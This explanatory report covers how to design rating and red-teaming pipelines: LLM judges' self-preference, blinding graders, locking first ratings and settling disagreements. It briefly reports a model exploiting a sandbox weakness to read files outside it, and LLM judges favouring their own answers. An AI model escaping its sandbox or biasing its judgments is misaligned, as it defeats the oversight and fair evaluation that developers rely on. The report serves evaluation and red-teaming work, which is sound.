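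The studies also differed in what the judges could recognise without a label. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that models could often recognise their own unlabelled answers to questions about long texts. Judges that had answered wrongly were more likely to prefer their own answer if they recognised it as theirs (a correlation of 0.63). Replacing just two words with synonyms reduced both the recognition and the preference.

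Names may have made so little difference to self-preference on the medical questions because a judge that recognises its own style learns little from a name. The sets of story elements had no style to recognise. Each model had typical choices, and a simple classifier could identify which model had chosen a set about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but the judges apparently didn't use these patterns. They therefore learned something new from the words "your own selection".

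Style is not the only cause of self-preference. Mahbub and Feng also had each judge rewrite the competing answer in its own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. Once the styles matched, the judge seemed to choose the answer whose content it agreed with, which was usually its own. This is a more serious problem for a rating panel, because a model that gets a drug interaction wrong in its answer will probably make the same mistake when it judges that answer. Hiding the model's name or paraphrasing the text can't correct that.

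Estimates of self-preference also depend on how researchers control for quality. In the blind experiment by Chae and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than other models' sets, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best. When the researchers controlled for quality and strictness and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, average self-preference was close to zero (0.003 points). With those two judges included, the average was 0.18 points, though the effect was not significant in a version of the calculation that let the bias vary between judges.

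The medical study controls for quality differently, by comparing different judges' ranks for the same answer. This rules out the explanation that good models rank themselves highly because they write better answers. But the comparison can't show which judge is right when they disagree. Doctors had not finished rating the answers, so in some cases a model may have ranked its own answer higher because of a real strength that the other judges missed.

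The size of the 2025 result is also partly due to its format. Each judge had to pick the best of three posts, which magnifies a slight preference, and the same labels changed the quality ratings much less. The 50-point figure is an extreme from a small experiment with only ten titles and three judges, so it shouldn't be taken as the usual effect of a name. False labels are a less likely explanation, because Chae and colleagues found that "own" and "other" had the same effect whether they were true or false. They also found a smaller effect on research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores.

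A company should therefore hide models' names from LLM judges, which costs nothing, and avoid telling a model that it is reviewing its own work. It should also keep each model from judging its own answers or those of closely related models. In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own developer's models 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol were the only judge on a leaderboard, its own answers would rank nearly three places out of eight higher than under the other judges, even with every name hidden.

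## What red teamers and those who grade their findings should know

Some companies pay people to make a model misbehave so that they can fix its faults before the public encounters them. In this work, known as red teaming, finders look for faults and graders decide how serious each one is. Grading is a rating task, so the usual reasons for hiding information apply. Finding is different because nobody averages the results, and the company wants to know about a fault even if only one finder in fifty discovers it. Independence matters for finders mainly because people who haven't seen each other's work are more likely to look in different places.

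### What finders should know about the model

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers made nearly 39,000 attempts to elicit harmful outputs. The paper lists what information a red team should have about the models as an open question. The crowdworkers didn't know which model they were testing. That made sense because the researchers wanted to compare models with different safety measures, and a crowdworker who knew she had the best-protected model might have tried harder or given up sooner, which would have distorted the comparison.

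If a company only wants a list of faults in one product, hiding the product's name from red teamers mostly wastes their time. How much they should know about its safeguards depends on whom they are imitating. A former employee might know which filters the company uses, but an ordinary customer wouldn't. A fault that only a fully briefed red teamer could find is still worth fixing, but it is weak evidence of what customers will run into. The company should therefore record what each red teamer knew.

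### Finding faults together or apart

The main arguments for showing red teamers what others have already found are that they won't waste time on duplicates and can probe known weaknesses more deeply. Research on brainstorming suggests that sharing findings also has a drawback.

In *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) asked German school students to suggest ways of improving relations with foreign workers. In 15 minutes, four students talking together produced an average of 32 different ideas, while four students in separate rooms produced 84. The groups had three good ideas, against 13 for the students working apart. Students who expected the researchers to assess only their combined output produced fewer ideas, but the gap remained (24 together, 65 apart). Each average came from only three sets of four students, but people working apart had also done better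 in 18 of 22 earlier experiments.

The researchers had removed duplicates before counting, so avoiding overlap isn't enough of a reason to put finders in one room.

A later experiment by Diehl and Stroebe showed why the groups did badly. People sat in separate rooms with signal lights that let only one of them speak at a time. They produced 38 ideas when they could hear each other and 46 when they couldn't, a difference that chance could explain. People who could ignore the lights produced 103. Waiting for a turn caused most of the loss, and *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a later review, also names it as the major cause. This is a good argument against red teaming in a meeting, but it doesn't apply to a shared written list, which people can read and add to at any time.

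A list can still narrow what people think of. *Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes experiments by Kohn and Smith in which students typed suggestions for improving their university while seeing between one and twenty common suggestions from a supposed partner. Students who saw more suggestions produced about as many ideas as the others, but their ideas were less novel and fell into fewer categories. Among students who saw common suggestions in the first half of a session, those who then spent five minutes on an unrelated task produced 86% more ideas in the second half than those who carried on. Search engines may have a similar narrowing effect. PsyPost reports that groups of people working independently had more varied ideas without internet access.

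Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan combined 43 studies of designers in *Fixation or inspiration?* (2015) and found that seeing examples reduced the variety of designers' ideas but made the ideas more novel. The gain in novelty was largest with a single, uncommon example. That may explain the conflict with Kohn and Smith, who showed people common ideas and often many of them.

Red teamers who see a list of fifty faults in medical advice will probably find another fault in medical advice. That is useful if the company has just fixed those fifty and wants to know whether the fix covers close variants, but less useful if nobody has checked what the assistant does with a user's calendar. The comparison with brainstorming is loose, though, because a red teamer can test each idea immediately and drop it if the model behaves well.

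### How red teams share what they find

There is less direct evidence from red teams. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people tested a model for stereotypes about their own group. They struggled at first, and said that other participants' successful prompts would have helped more than the general templates they received, though the study didn't test this.

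Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that some gave red teamers complete worked examples while others gave none. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions and gave them to an AI attacker, which made more than 20,000 attempts on five models. It succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Other differences between the five sets could explain this gap. A success rate also can't show whether the attacker fixated on one fault, because each repeat counts as another success.

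Dividing up the work prevents duplicates, but it can leave gaps. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming. One belonged to a team of four who split a list of keywords among themselves and discussed only those keywords, so nobody was responsible for harms outside the list. Very open instructions can also leave gaps. Ganguli and colleagues gave their crowdworkers loose instructions to encourage creativity, and none of them tested the models' ability to write code.

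A company could instead tell red teamers which areas others have covered without showing them the findings. For example, it could say that nobody has tested the calendar, which points them to a gap and gives them nothing to copy.

### Splitting the finders

A company can also measure how sharing earlier findings affects its own red team. Suppose 20 red teamers each work alone for one day, ten starting with a list of those findings and ten without it. The company then merges duplicates, removes anything already on the list, and compares how many new faults each group found and how many areas it covered.

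The ten who started without the list can also provide an estimate of how many faults remain. The company divides them at random into groups A and B, and uses a method that ecologists use to count fish:

total faults ≈ (faults found by A × faults found by B) / faults found by both

If group A finds 40 faults, group B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, then B found 30% of A's faults. If B also found 30% of all the faults, the total is 100. Together the groups found 58, which leaves about 42. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious faults, which inflates the overlap. This method doesn't work if the second group has seen the first group's list, because they will deliberately avoid the faults on it.

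To get this information, the company has to accept 12 duplicates among 70 reports. That is worthwhile if a report takes ten minutes, but not if it takes a week. On the second day, after a break, the company can show everyone the full list and ask them to investigate further.

### What graders should and shouldn't see

Someone other than the finder should grade each finding. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people graded responses to one another's prompts, and the researchers excluded any grades people gave to responses to their own prompts. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), four graders judged 100 responses without knowing the mix of models or the success rates that automated graders had calculated.

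Graders should not see who found a fault, because they may defer to a senior colleague, as conference reviewers seemed to do. They should not see the finder's severity score either, because it would anchor their own, and the finder may have a reason to inflate it if the company pays more for serious faults. Managers may want lower scores. One red teamer in *Organization Matters* said his leaders had ordered the team to stop its attacks because "They want the blue team [the defenders] to win". Graders also should not know which model they are grading, so that its reputation doesn't affect the grade.

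Graders do need the facts that determine how much harm an output could cause. For example, "I have deleted your files" is serious if the assistant can delete files, but otherwise it is just false. The red teamer's report should state which tools and data the model had, which safeguards were on, whether the red teamer had access that the public lacks, and how many attempts it took. It can describe tools by what they do, such as "can send email", so that product names don't reveal the model.

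Graders also need to see the request. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated graders to the same replies. One, which reads only the reply, flagged 34 replies by Llama 3 that a human grader had not counted as harmful. Nearly all were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

Graders need a definition of harm. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave none. When different automated graders scored the same Llama 3 replies, the share of attacks rated successful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Some graders counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, while others counted only replies that could cause harm. A company can avoid this confusion by asking graders separately whether the model refused and whether its reply could cause harm. It should also match graders to subjects, since someone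 who can tell whether code works may not know whether a claim about a distant country is false.

### One finding, graded twice

In an invented example, a red teamer tests a pharmacy's chatbot by writing that she takes a blood thinner and has a bad back. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding, and adds it to her order. She grades this 4 ("severe") on a scale from 0 to 4.

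Three pharmacists then grade it. All three consider the advice dangerous, but two give it only a 2 because the customer still has to confirm the order. Suppose pharmacists who see the finder's score shift their own halfway towards it, about as far as the students in the Lorenz experiment moved, and that halves round up.

| | Finder's score hidden | Finder's score visible |
|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist | 2 | 3 |
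| Second pharmacist | 3 | 4 |
| Third pharmacist | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Grades of 3 or higher | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

If the company treats a grade of 3 or higher as serious, showing graders the finder's score turns a minority view into a unanimous one. The grades are no more spread out than before, so nothing in them looks wrong. Before rounding, the finder's opinion makes up half of each grade given after seeing her score. If the company had instead counted her as one of four graders, her opinion would have had a quarter of the weight, and the average would have been 2.75.

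She may have had a good reason for her 4, such as a confirmation page that gave no warning about blood thinners. That belongs in the report as a fact the pharmacists can check. Leaving facts out would also change the grades. A report that omitted the ordering tool would describe only bad advice, and one that omitted the confirmation step would make it look as if the chatbot had already sent the drug.

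### How far graders agree

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers regrade 1,000 attempts on a scale from 0 to 4. The reviewers and the red teamer who made each attempt had low agreement, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.32. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the grades to success or failure, and to as much as 0.55 when they also left out the red teamer's grade. If a third of attempts count as successes, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agree on about 77% of attempts, and 0.55 means 80%.

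That small rise could mean that finders judge their own work differently than other people judge it. But the reviewers could also discuss examples in a shared Slack channel, which may have brought their grades closer together. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and the models date from 2022, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

Some later studies report much higher agreement. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two graders' kappa for harmfulness ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the model and language. On 720 English replies, they disagreed about harm 32 times and never about whether the model had refused. These figures describe the grades before the two settled their differences, so they are a fair measure of their agreement.

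High overall agreement among graders can hide disagreement about which attacks succeeded. The eight automated graders that Wan and colleagues tested were unanimous on 89% of 1,040 replies, but nearly all of those were failed attacks. They split on 39 of the 48 replies that the human grader counted as successes. A company should therefore also report agreement for the findings that at least one grader considered harmful.

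Low agreement between graders can also mislead. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* reports agreement of 0.80 overall but only 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across all the models, graders disagreed most often about whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer. If a model rarely gives harmful replies, that trivial distinction may account for most of the disagreement about it.

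### When graders come from different groups

Graders can also agree because they have similar backgrounds. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a collection of safety ratings by a deliberately varied group of people, because earlier work had largely neglected differences between populations. According to *SimBench* (2025), one version has 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. Its 173 raters were balanced by gender and between the United States and India, and each question has about 72 answers. In one conversation, a user says he is fine, and the chatbot replies that he doesn't have to talk to it. Raters were asked whether they thought the reply was unsafe for any reason, and one person might find it considerate while another finds it cold. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) notes that the dataset's makers treat such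 differences as diversity rather than bias.

A made-up example shows why this matters for a small panel. Suppose 30 of 36 raters in one country call a reply unsafe, and 12 of 36 in another. The overall figure is 58%, which describes neither country. A majority of three graders from the first country would call the reply unsafe 93% of the time, compared with 26% for three graders from the second. Keeping the graders from seeing each other's labels wouldn't change this.

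With 36 raters in each country, a gap of less than about 23 percentage points on a single reply could easily be chance, so a company would have to look for patterns across many replies. It should record where its graders come from and report the groups separately when the question is whether people find a reply offensive or threatening. The answer to a factual question, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, doesn't depend on the grader's country.

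### Severity in published reports

Developers publish some red-team findings in system cards, which describe a model and its testing. Anthropic's system card covering Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The finder and the grader were separate, but the grader had built the model and knew its own reputation was at stake. Outside graders who knew what the files contained and what the model could do with them, but not which company had made the model, would have given readers a more independent rating.

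Findings may also come from several teams. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections for cyber testing by the UK AI Security Institute and for external red-teaming campaigns. If two teams mean different things by "severe", adding up their severe findings makes little sense. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team says it is an open question how to standardise the work so that organisations can communicate their methods and findings clearly. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the finders' instructions, or at least describing them if the exact wording could help someone misuse a model. Severity ratings need similar details, including who gave them, what the raters could see and how far they agreed before adjudication.

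## Setting up a pipeline: what to reveal at each stage

Information that would bias a first rating, such as a colleague's reason for calling an answer unsafe, can be useful after the rater has recorded it. Under staged disclosure, a company hides information until raters have recorded the judgment it could influence, and keeps some information hidden throughout.

### Deciding what to measure

The company should start by writing down the question each rating is meant to answer, whose judgment counts and what information that person needs. For the painkiller answer, the question might be "Would a pharmacist consider this answer safe for this user?" The company should then show only what helps a pharmacist answer that question, unless it has a good reason to show more.

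*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) offers 12 questions for finding problems before anyone starts rating. The researchers adapted the questions from a checklist for business decisions, and each concerns one cognitive bias, a general human tendency to judge irrationally. For example, the task's designer asks whether raters can tell how others judged an item, whether an early item could become a reference point for later ones (anchoring), and whether raters could gain anything by favouring certain items. When the researchers applied the checklist to 27 crowdsourcing papers, they judged that anchoring could have affected the ratings in 22 of them. Only eight of the 27 discussed any cognitive biases.

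They also tried the checklist on their own task, in which workers rated the viewpoint of search results on questions such as whether zoos should exist. In a pilot, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.21. Workers' first ratings correlated with the average of their later ones (0.31), which suggests anchoring, although the same pattern would appear if some workers rate more generously than others. They then dropped ambiguous search results and hired workers with better records. Alpha rose to 0.79 and the correlation almost disappeared.

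They made both changes at once, so nobody can tell which one helped. Dropping ambiguous items would raise agreement even if the workers were no less biased, and a company that dropped them would lose its borderline items. The checklist is useful for spotting risks, but as Draws and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't say how to remove them.

### Training raters on known answers

A calibration item is a practice item whose answer the company already knows. The course slides *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) recommend that raters pass a set of these items before they start. The slides contrast this with the common practice of sending raters a PDF of instructions and checking quality only after the data is collected.

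Calibration items may help even if nobody tells raters the right answers. Toker, Sarne and Schler, in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, had 1,640 people score how positive customer reviews were, from 1 to 5. The first few reviews acted as anchors, so people who began with very positive ones gave lower scores overall, and people who began with very negative ones gave higher scores.

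The researchers then had some people score three extra food reviews before the 15 that counted. They measured error as the distance between a person's score and a large group's average, minus the smallest distance possible with whole-number scores. The error was 0.58 points with no extra reviews, 0.54 with three random ones and 0.47 with three chosen ones. The chosen set began with a review that was neither very positive nor very negative, followed by a very negative one and then one near the middle of the scale. The last two also had to be reviews whose scores people largely agreed on. Choosing hotel reviews by the same rules cut the error from 0.21 to 0.16.

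People who had no calibration reviews improved with practice, and by the end of the 15 reviews they were about as accurate as the calibrated group had been from the start. A company should therefore expect calibration to help most when each rater judges only a few items. The "right" score in this study was just the crowd's average. For questions about doses, the company needs answers established independently of its raters, for example from a drug's official label. For matters of taste, it can use calibration items to show raters the range of quality and check that they understand the question, but not to teach them which poem to prefer.

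### When guidance becomes steering

Training can also teach raters to choose in a way that suits the company's algorithm. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to choose according to a formula, whereas researchers usually look for a formula that describes how people already choose.

Participants compared pairs of short routes that a vehicle took across a grid. Each move lost a point, a coin earned one and reaching the goal earned 50. The partial return formula assumes that people prefer the route that earns more points during the clip, while the regret formula assumes that they prefer the route that departs less from the best possible play. Suppose one route picks up a coin in three moves while driving away from the goal, for a score of −2, and the other heads straight for the goal in three moves, for a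 score of −3. People should prefer the first route according to partial return, but the second according to regret.

Participants who had learned to use either formula followed it more closely than untrained ones, with ten people in each group, but this didn't guarantee better training data. When the researchers used the partial-return formula to learn the game's reward from people's choices, the trained group's data produced worse play than the untrained group's. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness of that formula.

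Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" also moved choices slightly towards partial return. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third formula. The question did not move choices significantly towards that formula, but it did move them significantly towards regret, which the researchers had not intended.

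Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is plausible in a game where everyone has learned the same scoring rules, but less so for chatbot answers, since people often form a preference only when asked. The known rules also let the researchers notice when training had backfired, but a company collecting opinions about poems has no such rules to check against.

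One reasonable distinction is between training that explains the question and training that influences the answer. Telling raters to judge whether a dose is safe and ignore the writing style explains the question, while teaching them to favour long answers because the reward model predicts length well influences the answer. In Coyne's terms, a company that wants raters to apply its own policy can train them to follow a rule, but then it shouldn't describe their choices as evidence of what people prefer. If the company isn't sure which kind of training it is giving, it can give a random group of raters only neutral instructions and compare their labels with those of the trained raters.

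### Locking the first rating

After training, the rater judges each item without seeing anyone else's opinion, and the software locks her answer. Forensic science has the best-developed model for this stage. The FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint connected with the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on working in a fixed order, partly because an official inquiry found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. Examiners who have seen the suspect's print can begin to see its features in the print from the crime scene.

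Less direct hints also influence examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

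Under sequential unmasking, examiners analyse the crime-scene evidence and document their analysis before seeing evidence from the suspect. They can change the analysis afterwards if they document the change. Dror, Thompson and Meissner considered this too permissive in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), because documenting a biased change doesn't make it less biased. In their version, linear sequential unmasking, examiners also record how confident they are in the first analysis. If an examiner later wants to change a judgment she was sure of, the laboratory can have a colleague review it blind, or forbid the change. It can also limit the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it.

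On a rating screen, the pharmacist would read the conversation and the answer, choose a label, mark her confidence and write a one-line reason. The software would show her more information only after she had finished these steps. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method, which starts with the most relevant, most objective and least biasing information. The software would therefore point her to an overlooked message before showing her a colleague's opinion of it.

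For every revision, the software should record what it showed the pharmacist and when, the old and new labels, and her reason for the change. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for using the expanded method in casework, which a company could adapt. *A Digital Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded Toolkit for Information Management In Forensic Psychology* (Stephens and Neal, 2026) describes a plan to have about 600 mental health evaluators try a digital version on mock cases.

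### What a good order can't prevent

Showing biasing information late doesn't always protect the final judgment. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, most with no experience of such work, to assess the risk that a fictional sex offender would reoffend. A standard scale, based on facts such as his age and criminal record, put the risk below average. Participants then said whether their own estimate matched the scale.

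| What participants read | Share who departed from the scale |
|---|---|
| Only the facts the scale required | 48% |
| Those facts and irrelevant, damaging details together | 76% |
| The damaging details after completing the scale | 72% |

Nearly all of them deviated upwards. The data favoured no effect of order over a benefit by about 7.5 to one.

Critics of the experiment objected that the method calls for leaving irrelevant information out altogether. Oberlader and Verschuere replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) that psychologists who assess offenders often have no clear rule about what is irrelevant. The experiment also differed from a locked rating because participants had filled in the scale before they read the damaging details, but had not yet committed to an estimate of their own.

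Committing to a conclusion may not be enough either. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged from an autopsy how someone died, then changed their conclusions to fit other information about the case. Some of those changes were probably sensible, because the deaths all involved a single gunshot wound, and an autopsy may provide little evidence of whether such a death was murder.

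The company should therefore treat the locked first rating as its measure of independent judgment and store any revision separately. It also shouldn't reveal a model's name after the first rating just because that rating is locked. In forensics, whoever combines the evidence can add context later, and it won't be counted twice if the examiner hasn't already used it. A company can do the same with a model's track record. This is a reply to a persistent counterargument, mentioned in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, that context makes forensic decisions more accurate.

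### Giving raters anonymous feedback

The Delphi method is a model for what raters could see after the first rating. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Ted Gordon developed it at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, according to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*. Experts answer a question privately, a coordinator sends them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and they answer again. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* lists its features as anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and statistical aggregation. Anonymity is meant to limit the influence of powerful or dogmatic members, as *Individuals vs. BARD* explains, and repeated rounds let people reconsider in light of what others know.

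There is some evidence that this kind of feedback helps. In *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems*, analysts scored threats several times in one session. Feedback from the group made their successive scores more consistent and brought them closer to the threat levels the researchers had set with an expert's help. Greater consistency alone would be weak evidence, since everyone could have been following the same group score. The study didn't test the full Delphi method, and its scenario had a correct answer, which many preference pairs lack.

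The statistical summary is the riskiest part of Delphi for a rating pipeline, because people tend to follow an average more readily than a list of individual answers. Critics quoted in *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation* say Delphi forces consensus and is weaker when panel members can't explain their views. That study let members explain their views and didn't seek consensus.

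A company can keep the anonymity and the second round but leave out the average. The software would show raters one another's observations, such as the blood thinner that one pharmacist noticed, without labels or names, and ask whether any observation changes their rating. The company should set the number of rounds beforehand, because if rounds continue until everyone agrees, the last person to give in may do so only out of fatigue.

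### Settling disagreements

The right way to settle a disagreement depends on its cause. If raters disagree about a fact, someone should check it. If they disagree about what the company's policy means, the designers should decide and send the ruling to every rater. If they value different things, a third blind rater can provide a majority label for training, but the company should keep all three labels.

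A company can save money by calling in a third rater only when the first two disagree. Suppose it has 1,000 preference pairs and pays $3 a label. Having three people rate every pair takes 3,000 labels and costs $9,000. If two people rate each pair and agree on 700 of them, only the other 300 pairs need a third rating, so the total is 2,300 labels, or $6,900. When raters must choose A or B, the majority verdicts are the same under both schemes, because a third rater can't outvote two who agree.

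Under the cheaper scheme, the company can't see how many of the 700 agreed pairs a third rater would have disputed, but it can estimate the number. On each of the 300 disputed pairs, the third rater sides with one of the first two and outvotes the other. If the raters are interchangeable, each of the first two will be outvoted on about 150 pairs, and the third should be outvoted about as often. That can happen only where the first two agree, so a third rater would dispute about 150 of the 700 agreed pairs. To check, the company can send 70 of the 700, chosen at random, to a third rater and expect about 15 dissents. These checks and another 115 labels on items with known answers would bring the total to 2,485 labels, or $7,455.

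If raters copy each other, the scheme appears to save even more, but the final labels are less accurate. The two raters in the earlier kappa example are each right 80% of the time. If they work separately, 320 of the 1,000 pairs need a third rating, and 90% of the final labels are correct. If one copies the other on half the pairs, only 160 pairs need a third rating, but the share of correct labels falls to 85%.

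### What to show, and when

The table applies to ordinary ratings of a response's quality or safety.

| Stage | Other raters' labels | Raters' identities | Model's name | AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Show agreed answers to practice items, with reasons, to teach the standard | Hide, so that raters learn the reasons and not whom to follow | Hide, so that raters don't learn its style | Hide, so that raters learn to judge unaided |
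| First rating | Hide, to keep errors independent | Hide, to prevent deference and private deals | Hide, to keep reputation out of the score | Hide, to keep the human label separate |
| Revision | Hide the label, but show the observation behind it, which raters can check | Hide, but state relevant expertise if raters can't check the point | Hide, because it says nothing new about the text | Hide the verdict, but show any source or passage it relies on |
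| Adjudication | Show after the adjudicator has recorded a verdict, so that she can answer objections | Hide, so that seniority doesn't decide | Hide, for the same reason as in the first rating | Show after her verdict, if it raises a point she can check |
| Audit | Show, to look for copying | Show rater numbers, to trace errors and collusion | Show, to look for favouritism | Show, to measure how often raters followed it |

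Some factual checks are exceptions because raters can't do them without extra information. Raters need to know which company made the model to judge its reply to "Which company made you?", and they need sources an AI system found to check some medical claims. The company should show this information on those items only.

Raters' safety is another exception. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter point out that the work can expose people to violence, hate speech and abuse, and that the psychological harm is well documented. A rater should know before she opens an item that it may contain graphic violence, even though the warning hints at the label. The company can weaken the hint by warning her about a whole batch that includes harmless items. She should be able to skip an item without losing pay. The company should record how often raters skip, because those who continue may be less easily disturbed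 and so judge the content less harmful.

The last exception to hiding model names is rating a whole product, because customers also react to the name. A separate group should give these ratings, since raters who have seen the names are harder to blind later.

### Testing the pipeline

A company can test whether hiding a piece of information matters for its own raters by showing it to a random half of them. To test an AI verdict on pairs of responses of similar quality, for example, it gives everyone the same pairs and instructions but shows the verdict to only one group. Before the test starts, the company chooses its main measure, which is the difference between the groups in how often raters' choices match the AI's verdict.

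For an 80% chance of detecting a shift, with the usual 5% significance threshold and choices close to evenly split, the number of independent labels each group needs is roughly:

labels per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / shift²

For a shift of 7.5 percentage points, that is about 700, the same number as in the earlier test of models' names.

Labels from one person aren't fully independent, since some people lean towards longer or more cautious answers. If each rater gives k labels and the correlation between one rater's labels is r, the company has to multiply the number of labels it needs by 1 + (k − 1)r. With five labels each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4, so each group needs about 980 labels from 196 people. The labels for both groups would cost $5,880.

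A company with few raters can't compensate by giving each of them more items. If labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, one rater's labels are never worth more than ten independent ones, so labels from 20 raters are worth at most 200 independent ones, however many items each person rates. A test with separate groups of raters would need more than 70 people in each group.

The alternative is to show or hide the verdict at random for each item, so that every rater works under both conditions and her general leanings affect both equally. This needs far fewer raters, but seeing the verdict on some items may change how a rater judges the others. It is a bad way to test the effect of showing models' names, because a rater who sees Claude's name on some answers may recognise its style in the rest.

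The test should also include items with known answers, because a shift towards the AI's choices shows that people followed it but not whether they were right to. The company needs to compare the groups' accuracy separately for items where the AI was right and items where it was wrong. Even if the result is near zero, there could still be a small effect, because with 700 independent labels in each group, the 95% interval extends about five points either way.

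### Warning signs

If agreement rises once the pipeline is running but accuracy on known items stays flat, there is reason to suspect that raters are copying each other. In the kappa example, independent raters would have had to become about 11 points more accurate to produce the same rise in agreement. Around 200 labels on known items before and after the change would usually be enough to detect a gain of that size.

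One innocent explanation is that the newer items are easier, as they were after Draws and colleagues dropped the ambiguous search results, so the company should compare similar items. Raters may also share the answers to known items, which would raise accuracy only on those items. Replacing the known items regularly makes sharing harder.

Hiding labels on the screen achieves little if raters talk to each other outside the tool. The check with a third rater can reveal this if she has no contact with the first two. When two raters work independently and agree on 84% of pairs, she should disagree with them on about 10% of the pairs they agree on, or seven out of 70. If they reached 84% by copying, as in the earlier example, she would disagree on about 29%, or 20 out of 70. Other signs that raters are talking include reasons with nearly identical wording and several labels arriving close together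 on the same item.

Raters may be chatting with each other because the instructions are confusing. If a company only punishes them, they will probably keep talking where it can't see them. It could instead give them an official place to ask what the instructions mean, send the answers to all raters, and ask them not to discuss items they are still rating.

Labels that depend on the order of items are another bad sign. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter recommend showing items to each rater in a random order, because a judgment can shift towards or away from the previous item, and quality can drop as raters tire. If the order is random, early items should get the same average score as late ones. If they don't, the company may need shorter sessions or calibration items at the start of each session.

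A similar check should cover the label changes raters make after seeing a colleague's observation. On items with known answers, raters should change their labels much more often when the observation is correct than when it is mistaken. If they change equally often in both cases, they are following their colleagues without checking whether the observations are correct.

### Publishing what raters saw

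Anyone who uses the ratings needs to know how the company collected them. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter ask developers to release their instructions and screenshots of the rating screen. They also recommend recording how long raters spend on each item, how confident they are and when they revise a label. The company should add what it revealed at each stage, how it settled disagreements, and both the first and final labels, with a number in place of each rater's name. If the company says the raters were blind, it should also report the blinding index.

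Developers often publish much less. The data company Surge reports that raters in its blind, side-by-side comparisons on 1,276 tasks preferred Microsoft's model MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its account doesn't explain how it hid the models' identities or whether it checked that raters couldn't recognise them. A short statement would answer most of these questions: "Raters saw two unnamed answers in random order and no other ratings. We recorded their first choices before showing them anything else. Afterwards, we asked them to guess which model had written each answer, and we publish their guesses with the results."
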